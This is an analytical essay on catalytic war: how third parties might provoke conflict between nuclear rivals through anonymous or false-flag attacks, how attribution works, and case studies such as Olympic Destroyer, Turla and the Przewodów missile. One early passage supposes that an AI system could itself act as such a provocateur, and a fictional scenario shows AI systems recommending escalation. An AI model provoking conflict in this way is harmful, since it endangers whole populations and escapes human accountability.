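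Finally, a provocateur could achieve many of the things it might want from a war without one. Catherine the Great wanted Austria and Prussia busy elsewhere, and a long military standoff on another frontier might have kept them nearly as busy as a war. In 1954, Israeli military intelligence wanted British troops to stay at the Suez Canal, which did not require a war between Britain and Egypt. That summer, it had a network of Egyptian Jews plant firebombs at American and British targets in Egypt, including libraries and cinemas. The planners hoped that people would blame local agitators and that the unrest would persuade Britain to keep its troops at the canal.

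### Who might still try

The Egyptian plot failed completely. The police caught the network, Egypt executed two of its members, and Britain withdrew from the canal anyway. Israel's defence minister lost his job over the affair, but neither Britain nor the United States attacked Israel. A state caught in a small provocation may face only a small punishment, though its agents can lose their lives.

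Most of the case against provoking a war assumes a provocateur with a country to lose and a nuclear bomb to set off. It is weaker for a group with no territory, or possibly an AI system, which offers no obvious target for retaliation. Such a group could rely on the rivals' nuclear weapons instead of its own. Johnson argues that provoking two nuclear powers is fast becoming more accessible to such groups than acquiring a nuclear weapon or building a "dirty bomb", which spreads radioactive material with ordinary explosives.

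Groups still have something to lose. They need money, safe houses and usually a government willing to tolerate them. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, al-Qaeda lost its camps in Afghanistan and the regime that had sheltered it. A group's hosts may restrain it because they expect to be punished in its place. Isolated groups have the least reason for restraint, but they also tend to have the fewest means.

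A provocateur might also want only a limited clash, such as a week of air strikes that ended a peace process. It would then expect much less harm to itself, but it cannot enforce the limit. According to The New York Review of Books, *Hawks, Doves, and Owls*, a Harvard report on avoiding nuclear war, argues that preventing a nuclear war means preventing any war between the two alliances, because nobody can know how a nuclear war might begin or whether anyone could control it. If a clash was worth 30 units to the provocateur, but had a one in twenty chance of growing into a general war that did it 1,000 units of harm, the expected harm of 50 units would outweigh the benefit.

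Schwartz and Derber argue from the Cold War record that American, Soviet and other leaders many times took such risks anyway, going ahead for political ends with actions they knew could lead to the use of nuclear weapons. Those leaders acted openly, and many thought vital interests were at stake. But if governments with so much to lose would run a small risk of nuclear war, a provocateur might too.

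Provocations that take little money or effort can also be repeated. If Omar Saeed Sheikh made the hoax calls after the Mumbai attacks, he made them from prison while under a sentence of death, when he could be punished little further. Someone in that position risks little by trying, even if the chance of success is tiny. If each attempt had an independent 2 percent chance of starting a war, fifty attempts would have a 64 percent chance of starting at least one.

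In practice the attempts would not be independent, because officials who have fallen for one false call will check the next more carefully. 2 percent is also probably too high for a telephone call on an ordinary day. The provocations people have most reason to attempt are mostly those least likely to start a war, unless the rivals are already close to fighting.

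## Anonymous attacks, false flags and the problem of blame

A third party that can strike without drawing suspicion to itself must still get the victim to blame its rival. If the victim suspects nobody in particular, or suspects some other enemy, the provocateur has committed an act of war without provoking the intended conflict. The second premise of the argument therefore requires the victim to be sure enough of its rival's guilt to act.

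### Ways to hide an attack

An anonymous attack, like the bomb on the naval base in the opening example, carries no sign of who made it. It is the simplest disguise because the provocateur has no false clues to get wrong, but it leaves the victim to decide whom to blame, which is a drawback if the victim has several enemies.

In a false flag attack, the provocateur plants signs that point to someone else, such as a uniform, a serial number or a piece of computer code. These signs give the provocateur more influence over whom the victim blames, but they also give investigators more to examine. A sign that doesn't fit the other evidence is worse for the provocateur than no sign at all, because it is evidence that somebody wanted to frame the rival.

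A double-sided provocation hits both rivals. Suppose C secretly sinks one of A's warships and, an hour later, one of B's. Each government knows that it did nothing and believes that the other attacked it. Each therefore takes the other's accusation for a cover story and the other's military alert for preparation for war.

The drawback is that C has to carry out two operations without being caught. The rivals can expose the plot if they share what they know and believe each other, because together they have evidence of two attacks that neither government ordered. Believing each other can be the harder part, as India and Pakistan showed when they argued over the origin of the hoax call in 2008.

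### How investigators work out who did it

Attribution draws on technical traces, intelligence about the suspects, and motive. How much the technical traces reveal depends on the weapon. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) quotes William Lynn, then US deputy defence secretary, as saying in 2010 that a missile comes with a return address and a computer virus generally does not. Satellites and radar can follow a missile back to its launch site, but they may not identify who owns the submarine that launched it, and they are no help with a bomb in a ship's hold.

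Nuclear forensics tries to trace a bomb to its source after it explodes. The debris contains isotopes, variants of an element that differ in mass, and their proportions depend on how the bomb's uranium or plutonium was produced. Specialists compare the debris with what they know about particular reactors, enrichment plants and uranium mines, so they need samples or records from the right site.

They also need time. North Korea carried out its first nuclear test on 9 October 2006 and announced it the same day. The United States collected air samples two days later, and its director of national intelligence confirmed a nuclear explosion on 16 October. Confirmation took a week even though everybody already knew which country to look at. An explosion in a city, however, would leave far more debris to analyze than an underground test.

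A perfect match would identify only where the material was made. If C stole plutonium from B, honest forensic work would trace it to B. *Uncertain Justice for Nuclear Terror* (2007) considers a policy of threatening to retaliate against any state that supplied the material for an anonymous attack, and concludes that its prospects as a deterrent are uncertain.

The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press think officials worry too much about the limits of forensics. In the Belfer Center's 2013 policy brief *States Will Not Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, they argue that governments usually solve terrorist attacks through telephone intercepts, computer surveillance, informants, routine detective work and tips from allies. Some of this evidence exists before the attack, so a government may identify the culprit within hours if it was already tapping their telephones, but may take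 years if it had never heard of them.

Motive is the quickest to assess, because it requires no evidence from the scene, and the easiest for a provocateur to exploit. C will choose a target that B has an obvious reason to attack. Motive can also count in a suspect's favour. After the bombing of Kassa, Moscow's wish to keep Hungary neutral was a reason to doubt that the Soviet Union was responsible.

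In the first minutes after an attack, a government has little to go on except motive and its existing suspicions. Intercepts may come within hours, but analysis of debris or computer code usually takes days or longer. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) lists the difficulty of "quick or exact" attribution among the features of cyber conflict that AI might change. A provocateur may succeed even if investigators eventually identify the right culprit, because the victim could retaliate against its rival before they finish.

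### The record on terrorist attacks

Lieber and Press also measured how often investigators identify the attackers. They used a database of more than 18,000 terrorist attacks from 1998 to 2008, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Who's Afraid of Nuclear Terrorism*. A review published by ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, puts the overall rate at only 40 to 45 percent.

The attribution rate rises steeply with the number of deaths. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a research group in Washington, Lieber and Press found a rate of 40 percent for attacks that killed at most four people and 73 percent for those that killed more than 100. They also found a rate of 97 percent for attacks that killed ten or more people in the United States or on the territory of a major ally. They argue that governments put more resources into finding the people behind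 a massacre, and they expect the search after a nuclear attack to be larger than any before it.

They add that the list of suspects would be short. Few countries sponsor terrorism, most terrorist groups have only one or two sponsors, and Pakistan was the only sponsor they counted that had a nuclear weapon or enough material to make one. They conclude that a state could not give terrorists a bomb and expect to stay anonymous.

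These percentages should worry a provocateur that fears punishment, but they are weaker evidence about whom the victim would blame at first. They count the cases that investigators eventually solved, not how long that took or how often the first suspect was wrong. They are also accurate only if the investigators were right. If a false flag fooled everyone, the database would list the framed group as the culprit and the attack would count as solved. Terrorists who claim their attacks, or make little effort to hide, are also much easier to identify than someone trying to frame an enemy.

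A short list of suspects also helps only if it includes the culprit. Lieber and Press argue that Pakistan would never entrust its survival to Hezbollah, the Lebanese group that Iran sponsors, so investigators who identified the group could easily work out which state was behind it. Their argument is convincing if the sponsor is choosing a partner it can rely on. But a provocateur that wanted Iran blamed could exploit the same reasoning by making its attack look like Hezbollah's.

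### A worked example

How a clue should change a government's suspicions depends on how likely the rival was to leave it, compared with a forger. Under Bayes' rule, the odds that the rival rather than a forger was responsible are the odds before the clue was found, multiplied by the ratio of those two likelihoods. All the figures that follow are invented.

Suppose that before anyone examines the evidence, A's analysts think B is nine times as likely as a third party to have carried out a cyberattack. They then find a fragment of code that B's hackers have used before. B's hackers are sometimes careful, so they would leave such a fragment with probability 0.6. A forger trying to frame B would leave it with probability 0.9, because that is the purpose of the forgery. The new odds are

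9 × (0.6 ÷ 0.9) = 6

The clue slightly lowers the probability that B did it, from 90 percent to 86 percent (odds of 9:1 to 6:1), even though it seems to incriminate B.

A second analyst does not take forgery seriously. She imagines that any third party would be a criminal or a spy with no interest in B, who would leave the fragment with probability only 0.05. Her odds are

9 × (0.6 ÷ 0.05) = 108

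At 108 to 1, she is 99 percent sure that B is guilty. The two analysts have the same evidence and initial suspicions, and disagree only about how a third party would behave. If she then finds a second fragment and treats it as independent of the first, her odds rise to 1,296 to 1. But a forger who copied one fragment could easily have copied both.

In a crisis, the first analyst might start with odds of 49 to 1 that B is guilty. The clue reduces them to about 33 to 1, so even after fully allowing for forgery, he is still 97 percent sure. This is why a provocateur times its attack for a confrontation that somebody else has started, which can do more to incriminate B than any clue the provocateur could plant.

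Baliga and colleagues recount a similar case from 1998, in which no one planted a clue. While the United States was preparing for possible military action over weapons inspections in Iraq, the Department of Defense discovered that intruders were taking sensitive data from its networks. The attacks came through Abu Dhabi, and an investigation code-named Solar Sunrise at first attributed them to Iraq. The United States even sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, but the culprits were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

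The same calculation applies if investigators find no fragment, or if they find one and then discover a flaw in it that is 25 times as likely in a forger's copy as in B's own work.

| What A's investigators find | Probability that B did it, in a calm period (9 to 1) | Probability that B did it, in a crisis (49 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| No fragment | 97% | 99.5% |
| A fragment, allowing for forgery | 86% | 97% |
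| A fragment, assuming forgery is very unlikely | 99% | 99.8% |
| A fragment with the flaw, allowing for forgery | 19% | 57% |

The flaw is good evidence of a forgery. It almost rules out B as the culprit in a calm period, but in a crisis B is still the more likely one.

The first row is more surprising. If analysts expect a forger to leave the fragment nine times out of ten, its absence makes them more suspicious of B. A provocateur that knew this would leave nothing, and then their figure of 0.9 would be wrong. The analysts need to know what a third party would do, which depends on what the third party expects them to believe.

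### How one suspect gives cover to the others

Baliga and colleagues built a game-theoretic model of this problem. One defender faces several potential attackers, at most one of which gets an opportunity to attack. The defender cannot see who did what and receives only a noisy signal, which represents everything it can learn about an incident, such as the target, the servers used and the style of any malicious code. It then decides whether to retaliate, and against whom.

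The defender can make three kinds of error: seeing an attack when there was none, missing one that happened, and blaming the wrong attacker. For more than a year, Iran missed the Stuxnet worm's attack on its nuclear centrifuges because it attributed the damage to faulty parts, incompetent engineers or domestic sabotage.

In the model's units, retaliating against a guilty attacker is worth some amount y, between 0 and 1, and retaliating against an innocent one is worth y − 1, which is a loss. If the defender believes that a suspect is guilty with probability β, retaliating against that suspect pays when

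β > 1 − y

So a defender that values correct retaliation at a quarter of a unit must be more than 75 percent sure.

The central result is that when one attacker becomes more aggressive, the others attack more often too. Whenever an attack occurs, the defender suspects the more aggressive attacker more and the others less. The others therefore run a smaller risk of retaliation, which encourages them to attack even though they have no agreement with the first attacker and nothing to gain from its attacks. The same researchers, Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, warn in *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works* that an American strategy focused only on China and Russia would tempt other adversaries to attack and could lead to retaliation against the wrong adversary.

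They also asked whom an attacker would choose to imitate. Other things being equal, it would pick a country that attacks often and is easy to imitate. It would also prefer one whose genuine attacks are easy to detect and identify. If B's attacks nearly always look like B's, the defender can normally trust signs that B is responsible, and a forger can exploit that trust. A defender that gets better at recognising a rival's attacks can therefore make that rival a more attractive country to frame.

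Better detection can lead to more attacks. In one of the paper's examples, Israel and Saudi Arabia could each attack Iran, which retaliates only when it is more than 75 percent sure who attacked. Iran misses a third of all attacks. Of the attacks it detects, all the Israeli ones and half the Saudi ones look Israeli. An attack that looks Israeli has a 76 percent chance of being Israeli, just enough for Iran to retaliate, and one that looks Saudi is certainly Saudi. The threat of retaliation limits Israel to attacking at four out of five opportunities and Saudi Arabia to one in two.

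Iran then improves its sensors and detects every Israeli attack, but the ones it used to miss look Saudi. An apparently Saudi attack is now more likely to be Israeli, so Iran stops retaliating for those. Saudi Arabia has less to fear and attacks at every opportunity. More of the apparently Israeli attacks are then Saudi, so Iran's confidence that Israel is behind them also falls below 75 percent. Iran stops retaliating altogether, and both Israel and Saudi Arabia attack whenever they can.

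In another example, North Korea is the only suspect. The United States discovers a snippet of code that only North Korea uses, but finds it in just a quarter of North Korean attacks. When an apparent attack lacks the snippet, American officials now consider a false alarm more likely and retaliate less often. North Korea responds by attacking at a third of its opportunities, up from a quarter. By contrast, reducing false alarms always strengthens deterrence in the model, as does detecting more attacks that the defender can attribute correctly.

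The attackers in the model want to escape blame, but they gain nothing when the defender retaliates against somebody else. A catalytic provocateur wants that to happen. This difference could reverse the model's conclusion that a defender readier to retaliate suffers fewer attacks from everyone, because a reputation for quick retaliation might encourage a provocateur that expected the defender's rival to be hit. The defender in the model also decides after a single signal, so it cannot wait while investigators look for more evidence.

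### Forged code at the Winter Olympics

On 9 February 2018, shortly before the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, malicious software later known as Olympic Destroyer shut down display monitors and Wi-Fi. It also took the Games' website offline, so visitors could not print their tickets, and disabled ski gates and lifts at a nearby resort.

Researchers soon found clues pointing to different attackers. Three days after the attack, the Israeli company Intezer announced a connection to Chinese hackers. Analysts at Cisco, an American technology company, noticed similarities to NotPetya, a destructive program that had spread around the world the year before. American prosecutors later attributed NotPetya to Russian officers. Others thought Lazarus, a hacking group that researchers generally link to North Korea, was responsible for the attack.

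The Russian security company Kaspersky found the strongest clue on 13 February. Programs built with Microsoft's standard tools usually contain a hidden "Rich header", which records the components used to build them. The header in Olympic Destroyer's file-erasing module was identical to one in known Lazarus files and matched nothing else in Kaspersky's collection.

But the header did not match the program it was attached to. It described a file made with Visual Studio 6, a set of programming tools from 1998, while the program referred to a component that did not exist at that time and had start-up code from the 2010 version. Somebody had copied the header from a Lazarus file. Kaspersky also found another version of the eraser, uploaded from France on the day of the attack, with a genuine header. According to its time stamp, the attackers had built this version less than two hours after the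 attack began. Kaspersky thought they had been in a hurry and had forgotten to fake the header.

There were other reasons to doubt that North Korea was responsible. Kaspersky's *OlympicDestroyer is here to trick the industry* points out that Lazarus protected its programs with passwords of more than 30 characters, whereas this one used "123". North Korea also had little motive, since Kim Jong-un's sister was at the opening ceremony.

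The disguise soon began to fail. Five days after the attack, Recorded Future's *Targeting of Olympic Games IT Infrastructure Remains Unattributed* (2018) raised the possibility that the mixture of clues was itself a false flag. Kaspersky published its proof on 8 March, 27 days after the attack, according to CCDCOE's *Olympic Destroyer (2018)*, an entry in an online guide to cyber law.

Identifying the culprit took much longer. Anonymous American officials blamed Russian military intelligence, the GRU, within weeks. Kaspersky saw methods that a Russian-speaking group had used before, but did not rule out that someone was framing that group too. Kaspersky is a Russian company and may have had its own reasons to be cautious, but its evidence that the header was forged does not depend on who forged it.

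In October 2020, 32 months after the attack, a US grand jury charged six GRU officers over cyberattacks that included Olympic Destroyer. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020) links the operation to the ban on Russian athletes competing under their own flag, and notes that the charges are only accusations. The Christian Science Monitor's *Russian intelligence officers charged by US for cyberattacks* reports that prosecutors described a failed "false flag" attempt to blame North Korea. The UK government's *UK exposes series of Russian cyber attacks against Olympic and Paralympic Games* (2020) says that the GRU unit tried to pass as both North Korean and Chinese hackers.

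If these accounts are right, Russia wanted to spoil the Games and avoid the blame. Nothing in the charges suggests that it hoped to start a war between North and South Korea. The case is useful evidence of how well a false flag can withstand investigation, but it was not an attempt at catalytic war.

### Borrowed tools

Turla, a hacking group that researchers widely associate with Russia, broke into the systems of an Iranian hacking group and used that group's own tools and servers to spy on others. This disguise left less room for mistakes. NSA (2019), an advisory from the US National Security Agency, reports that Turla obtained lists of the Iranians' current victims, credentials for their servers, and the code to build its own versions of their tools.

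Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said that attacks against more than 35 countries would have looked Iranian to the victims. In a statement quoted in Dark Reading's *Russian Hackers Using Iranian APT's Infrastructure in Widespread Attacks*, it also said that the Iranians almost certainly did not know what Turla was doing. An investigator who examined the tools would have found no forged header, because the tools were Iranian.

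In January 2018, the NCSC reported that Turla was using two of these tools, Neuron and Nautilus, according to CISA's *NSA and NCSC Release Joint Advisory on Turla Group Activity* (2019). The security company Symantec described one attack through the Iranian group's infrastructure in June 2019. The British and American agencies revealed the wider operation that October, 21 months after the first report.

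The agencies have made little of their evidence public. NCSC's *Advisory* (2019) cites NCSC investigations and information from partners and industry. Paul Chichester, NCSC's director of operations, told reporters that "the weight of evidence" pointed to Turla, according to Computing's *Russian hackers hijacked Iranian cyber-attack infrastructure to launch attacks on the UK*. Since the tools were authentic, investigators presumably had to find out who was using them, which depends more on intelligence about the suspects than on the code.

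Turla was collecting intelligence, and it may have valued the extra access more than the disguise. A provocateur with the same access could have damaged a power grid or a military network, and the victim would have found real Iranian software and servers used in the attack.

### How much comfort to take from the failures

Both disguises failed, which is some evidence that specialists are hard to deceive. A forger has to imitate another group's tools, habits and timing at once, without knowing which details the investigators will check. Olympic Destroyer's creators understood an obscure part of a file format well enough to fake it, but a single rushed act of copying helped expose them.

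But as with the historical cases, undiscovered successes are missing from the record. Defectors, leaks and opened archives should expose some of them eventually. If few came to light over several decades, that would suggest successes are rare, but state hacking on this scale is too recent for the lack of revelations to mean much yet. Forgers can also learn from published investigations such as Kaspersky's report, which shows that a copied header must match the program it is attached to.

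How good a disguise must be also depends on how long the provocateur needs it to last. Experts had good reason to doubt North Korea's guilt within five days, which is quick for an investigation but much too slow for a government that believes missiles are on the way. In the Olympic case, competing companies in several countries also had copies of the malware and could correct one another in public. A military investigation might lack these advantages. Few governments can analyse the debris of a nuclear explosion, and a rival may not trust their results.

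To avoid a catalytic war, however, the victim only has to doubt that its rival is guilty, which can be much easier than finding the provocateur. The forged header cast serious doubt on the case against North Korea more than two and a half years before the grand jury charged anyone, though it did not reveal who had put it there.

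## Why a state might retaliate before it knows who attacked

How much doubt a government will tolerate about who attacked depends on what it expects to lose by waiting. It has time to check a suspicious clue if it can safely wait a month, but if it expects to lose its bombers within the hour, it may act on evidence it would reject in peacetime. Kobe's 1962 theory of catalytic war treated suspicion and retaliation separately, with separate matrices for the two, according to *Non-State Terrorism and Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Hayes, 2018).

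### Schelling's argument

Schelling treated even accidental war as a problem of deterrence, because starting a war takes a decision. A government thinking of attacking normally compares war with peace, but a frightened government compares a war that it starts now with the worse war it may suffer if it hesitates, so an attack can look like the cautious choice. If its rival's weapons are good for striking first, they give the frightened government a reason to hurry instead of deterring it.

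The argument depends on a large advantage for the side that strikes first. Schelling found it hard to imagine how mischief or momentary panic could push anyone into a full-scale war without that advantage.

Where that advantage exists, each side expects the other to be in a hurry too, as in Kahn's example of the accidental submarine launch. Either side may then attack only to strike first. Pool called this third-order escalation and described it as an infinite regress, since each side must guess what the other is guessing about it. He thought weak conventional forces made the problem worse, because a country that can answer a provocation only with nuclear weapons frightens its rival more than one that can answer with a few battalions.

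Survivable forces on both sides ease this fear, because each side knows that the other can wait without losing its ability to retaliate. Schelling's example was airborne alert, which keeps some armed bombers in the air at all times. Even if the practice causes more accidents, it may make accidental war less likely, because the state flying the bombers has less need to react at once.

Schelling saw warning systems and survivable forces as partial substitutes. Both help a country retaliate after a surprise attack, and both compete for the same money, but only survivable forces let a government delay its decision while the evidence is ambiguous. A third party trying to provoke a war would therefore much prefer a victim that had spent its money on warning systems. Schelling admitted that an enemy who expects a careful, measured response may be less afraid to attack.

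### How sure a government has to be

A simple threshold captures much of this argument. All the numbers in it are illustrations. Suppose that a victim must choose between striking its rival now and waiting until it knows who attacked. Let p be the probability that the rival is guilty, W the cost of a mistaken war, and A the extra loss from waiting if the attack is real. Striking has an expected cost of (1 − p) × W, and waiting has an expected cost of p × A. The victim should strike only if

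p > W ÷ (W + A)

Suppose W is 100. A victim with exposed forces might lose 80 units by waiting, which puts its threshold at 56 percent. If its forces could survive an attack, it might lose only 5, and the threshold would rise to 95 percent.

In the earlier example of the planted code fragment, an analyst who allowed for forgery was 86 percent sure of the rival's guilt in a calm period and 97 percent sure in a crisis. The exposed victim would strike in both cases. The victim with survivable forces would wait in the calm period, but in the crisis its confidence would be just above the threshold for striking. It would hold back at 97 percent only if it lost no more than about 3 units by waiting. Survivable forces may therefore not be enough to prevent a strike if the crisis has already convinced everyone that the rival is to blame.

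The formula can also exaggerate the case for striking. The victim loses by waiting only if the rival plans another attack that an immediate strike would blunt, and proof that the rival carried out the first attack does not show that it plans a second. If a guilty rival had only a one in ten chance of attacking again, the exposed victim's expected loss would fall from 80 units to 8, and its threshold would rise to 93 percent.

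A state needs less certainty to justify a smaller reply. If a mistaken cyber operation against the rival would do 10 units of harm instead of 100, a victim that would lose 5 by waiting should act once it is 67 percent sure the rival is responsible. A provocateur therefore has a much better chance of getting the wrong country punished than of starting a war.

So far the calculation leaves out the haste that each side expects of the other. An innocent rival might attack because it thinks the victim is about to blame it. If the chance of that is q, waiting could lead to war on worse terms even though the rival did nothing, and the threshold becomes

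p > K ÷ (K + A), where K = W − q × (W + A)

| Chance that an innocent rival attacks out of fear | Threshold with exposed forces (A = 80) | Threshold with survivable forces (A = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 56% | 95% |
| 25% | 41% | 94% |
| 50% | 11% | 90% |

The risk that a frightened rival will attack matters little to a victim whose forces could survive the attack, but it is decisive for a victim whose forces are exposed. Once that risk passes 56 percent, the exposed victim does better to strike, even if it knows that the rival did not carry out the original attack.

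Leaders also consider their own losses. *Mutually Assured Support* argues that an American president would face overwhelming political pressure to respond decisively after a terrorist nuclear attack, and that an instinctive response could do enormous damage without deterring anyone. A president who expects to lose office by waiting will act as if A were larger than it is for the country.

### When a provocation makes both sides more hostile

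A provocation can work even when everybody knows who is responsible. Baliga and Sjöström, in *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict*, a 2012 paper in economics, model two leaders who each choose between a hawkish action, such as sending troops to a border, and a dovish one. Each leader knows what a hawkish action would cost him, c, but not what it would cost the other. A leader who is dovish while the other is hawkish loses d. One who is hawkish while the other is dovish gains μ, less his cost. If the other leader will be hawkish with probability h, the net benefit of choosing the hawkish action is

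μ − c + (d − μ) × h

When d is larger than μ, each leader becomes more hawkish as his fear that the other will be hawkish grows. If μ = 20, d = 80 and c = 50, a leader turns hawkish once he thinks the other is more likely than not to do so. If the values of μ and d are swapped, he is hawkish only if he expects the other to be dovish, and backs down if he expects the other to be hawkish. Kellogg Insight's *A Strategy for Peace* (2012) illustrates the first case with Schelling's example of a homeowner with a gun who meets an armed burglar. Neither wants to shoot, but each suspects that the other is about to.

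Baliga and Sjöström then add an extremist who wants one of the leaders, say his own country's, to be hawkish. Everybody knows what he wants. Unlike the rival, he knows how reluctant his leader is to be hawkish, but he can only send a public message. He has no reason to provoke anyone if his leader will be hawkish anyway or will never be hawkish. But some leaders would stay peaceful if left alone and turn hawkish if they expected the rival to. When the extremist provokes the rival, the rival concludes that the extremist's leader is one of these and will turn hawkish. So the rival turns hawkish too, unless it is dovish under all circumstances. The leader foresees this and turns hawkish, as the rival expected.

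The extremist does harm even when he is silent. If he would have provoked the rival only on behalf of a wavering leader, the rival takes his silence as a sign that the leader is either firmly peaceful or firmly aggressive. That rules out many of the types of leader who would have stayed peaceful, so the rival becomes warier. Both leaders would be better off without the extremist, even if one of them shares his views.

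Baliga and Sjöström apply the model to the attack on India's parliament in December 2001. They attribute the attack to militants sponsored by Pakistan's military intelligence service, the ISI, although Pakistan denied involvement. India mobilised for war, and Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, moved troops from the Afghan border to the Indian one, which eased pressure on militants inside Pakistan. The armies faced each other for months but did not go to war.

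The extremist in the model is not quite a catalytic provocateur, because he would prefer the rival to stay dovish and a hawkish action can fall far short of war. Still, the result weakens the claim that a catalytic war requires the victim to blame the wrong party. India could correctly identify who sent the gunmen and still frighten Pakistan by mobilising.

In the model, the extremist has no power if each side tends to back down when the other is aggressive, because a provocation that made the rival more hawkish would make his own leader more dovish. Baliga and Sjöström (2016), in *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, find that the sides behave this way when conflict is very damaging or the advantage of moving first is small. War between nuclear powers is about as damaging as a conflict can be, and survivable forces reduce the advantage of moving first, so a provocateur's prospects look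 poor. But the same paper finds that when conflict is more damaging, the two sides are also more willing to challenge each other, because each expects the other to concede, so they may get into a crisis without a provocateur.

The simplest solution would be for the leaders to agree to ignore provocations. Baliga told Kellogg Insight, "The tricky thing is that both sides have to ignore provocation." In the 2012 model, a leader who gains enough popularity from responding aggressively cannot keep such an agreement. With the numbers above, and under some technical assumptions, a reward of more than 60 units rules out a more peaceful response.

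### A terrorist bomb and the major powers

Robert Ayson, a scholar of strategic studies, described another route in *After a Terrorist Nuclear Attack* (2010). Suppose terrorists explode a nuclear bomb in an American city. Officials who doubt that terrorists could have built it will ask which state supplied it. They will soon rule out close allies, but may take longer to rule out Russia and China, especially if relations are already bad. Meanwhile, the president will probably put American nuclear forces on higher alert. Moscow or Beijing might think the United States is preparing to attack them and be tempted to strike first.

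Ayson, whom Hayes quotes, thought it "just possible" that a terrorist attack could start a chain of events leading to a massive nuclear exchange. In his scenario, the United States only has to alarm Russia or China, even without accusing them, and the terrorists do not have to want a war between the major powers. Hayes adds that each nuclear state would choose its moves partly by guessing how the others would interpret them, and that they might have very different ideas of one another's motives.

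An alert may also last longer than the mistake that caused it. Schelling pointed out that when both sides are on extraordinary alert, the first to relax gives the other a chance to attack, so both could be afraid to stand down even if they knew the emergency was over.

AI systems that interpret military activity could speed up this kind of spiral. Johnson (2022), in *AI, Autonomy, and the Risk of Nuclear War*, imagines a war that begins at 6:30 a.m., when a Taiwanese patrol boat collides with a Chinese drone vessel and sinks it. Within twenty minutes, bots, deepfakes and false-flag operations have inflamed the crisis. An American AI system classifies Chinese troop and missile movements as a major threat and recommends a show of force. A Chinese system interprets the American response as a sign that an attack is coming and recommends striking first. At 7:55 the American system recommends a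 limited nuclear strike.

The story is fictional and can illustrate how an 85-minute war might unfold, but it is not evidence that one is likely. Its human leaders approve the attacks, and Johnson reports a broad consensus among nuclear-armed states that AI should not make launch decisions. He also argues that AI could give commanders a clearer picture and more time to decide, and could make retaliatory forces harder to destroy. AI could therefore move the threshold in either direction by making it more or less dangerous to wait.

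### Wargames, surveys and the record on cyberattacks

Most experiments on the question have found some restraint. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) ran a wargame with 580 players about a crisis between nuclear powers. They varied whether the players' own nuclear command system was open to hacking and whether the players had a secret way to hack the rival's. Players who feared for their own system had no immediate incentive to strike first. The greater danger came from players who could hack the rival's system, because confidence in that ability made them more willing to target its nuclear forces.

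Schneider told The Record that she generally puts players in groups of four to six, with roles such as head of state and finance minister. If all 580 played in groups of that size, the experiment produced roughly 100 to 145 group decisions, a more meaningful sample size than 580. The players were also unsure whether their systems would work, which is different from being unsure who had attacked them. The related paper *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* argues that highly centralised command networks can create incentives for deliberate nuclear escalation. A country whose command depends on a few central points may lose a great deal by waiting, even if its missiles are safe.

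Survey experiments have tested more directly how uncertainty about the attacker affects support for retaliation. *Cyberattacks and public opinion* (2024) asked 2,025 Americans to choose between hypothetical responses to cyberattacks. Georgia Tech's *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks* (2024) gives an example in which intelligence sources were 70 percent certain that China was behind one attack and 40 percent certain that the United Kingdom was behind another. The scenarios also varied the means of retaliation and the risk of escalation. Respondents were less willing to retaliate when the government was less certain, but their answers also depended on which country was suspected and on their own political party.

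It is easier to win support for punishing a country that people already distrust, which should encourage a provocateur. Respondents who demand less proof against China than against Britain may be counting the same suspicion twice, because a certainty of 70 percent should already reflect that China is the more plausible attacker. They could also have a good reason, since retaliating against an ally by mistake would do a different kind of damage.

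Uncertainty may affect the severity of retaliation more than whether it happens. Sukin and Hedgecock argue that deniable attacks are more likely to bring retaliation, but of a milder kind. That is compatible with the survey if people will support a small reply on weak evidence. *Responding to uncertainty* argues that the certainty and timing of attribution influence escalation more than the type of attack or the damage it does. Yet The National Interest's *American Public Reticent to Retaliate Against SolarWinds Hack* contrasts Americans' reluctance to retaliate for a 2020 hack of government agencies with their quick support for retaliation after hypothetical physical attacks. Attribution may explain part of this difference, because people expect a hack to be harder to trace than a missile.

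It is unclear how much a denial would help an innocent rival. *Denying the Obvious* reports experiments in which denials had a significant calming effect, even when the attacker's identity was obvious. In an earlier experiment about an explosion at a NATO base, American support for an air strike or war was not significantly different when Russia denied responsibility than when it claimed responsibility. In a catalytic war, the rival's denial would be true, but a guilty rival would tell the victim the same thing.

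These respondents were not reacting to the real loss of a city, and the public does not decide whether to launch. The record on cyberattacks is somewhat reassuring. *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020) reports the optimists' argument that no cyberattack had yet warranted an armed response. The nearest exception was in May 2019, when Israel bombed a building in Gaza that it said Hamas hackers were using, but the two sides were already exchanging fire that weekend. A cyberattack would probably provoke a war only if it happened during a crisis or caused physical destruction.

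### The missile at Przewodów

On 15 November 2022, Russia fired nearly a hundred missiles at Ukraine. At about 3:40 that afternoon, a missile hit a grain facility in Przewodów, a village in NATO member Poland a few kilometres from the Ukrainian border, and killed two men.

By early evening, Poland's prime minister had called an urgent meeting of his security committee. About four hours after the explosion, the Associated Press, citing a senior American intelligence official, reported that Russian missiles had crossed into Poland. The Pentagon said it could not confirm the report. Latvia's defence minister blamed Russia anyway, and Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, called the explosion a Russian attack on collective security. Russia's defence ministry denied responsibility and called the Polish reports a deliberate provocation. Later that evening, Poland raised the readiness of some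 military units.

Shortly after midnight, Poland's foreign ministry said the missile was Russian-made and summoned the Russian ambassador, but President Andrzej Duda said Poland had no conclusive evidence of who had fired it. Before dawn in Poland, President Joe Biden met allied leaders at a summit in Bali and told reporters that the trajectory made a launch from Russia unlikely. Around midday on 16 November, Duda and NATO's secretary general, Jens Stoltenberg, both said it was probably a stray Ukrainian air-defence missile. The Associated Press withdrew its story. Zelensky at first insisted the missile was not Ukrainian.

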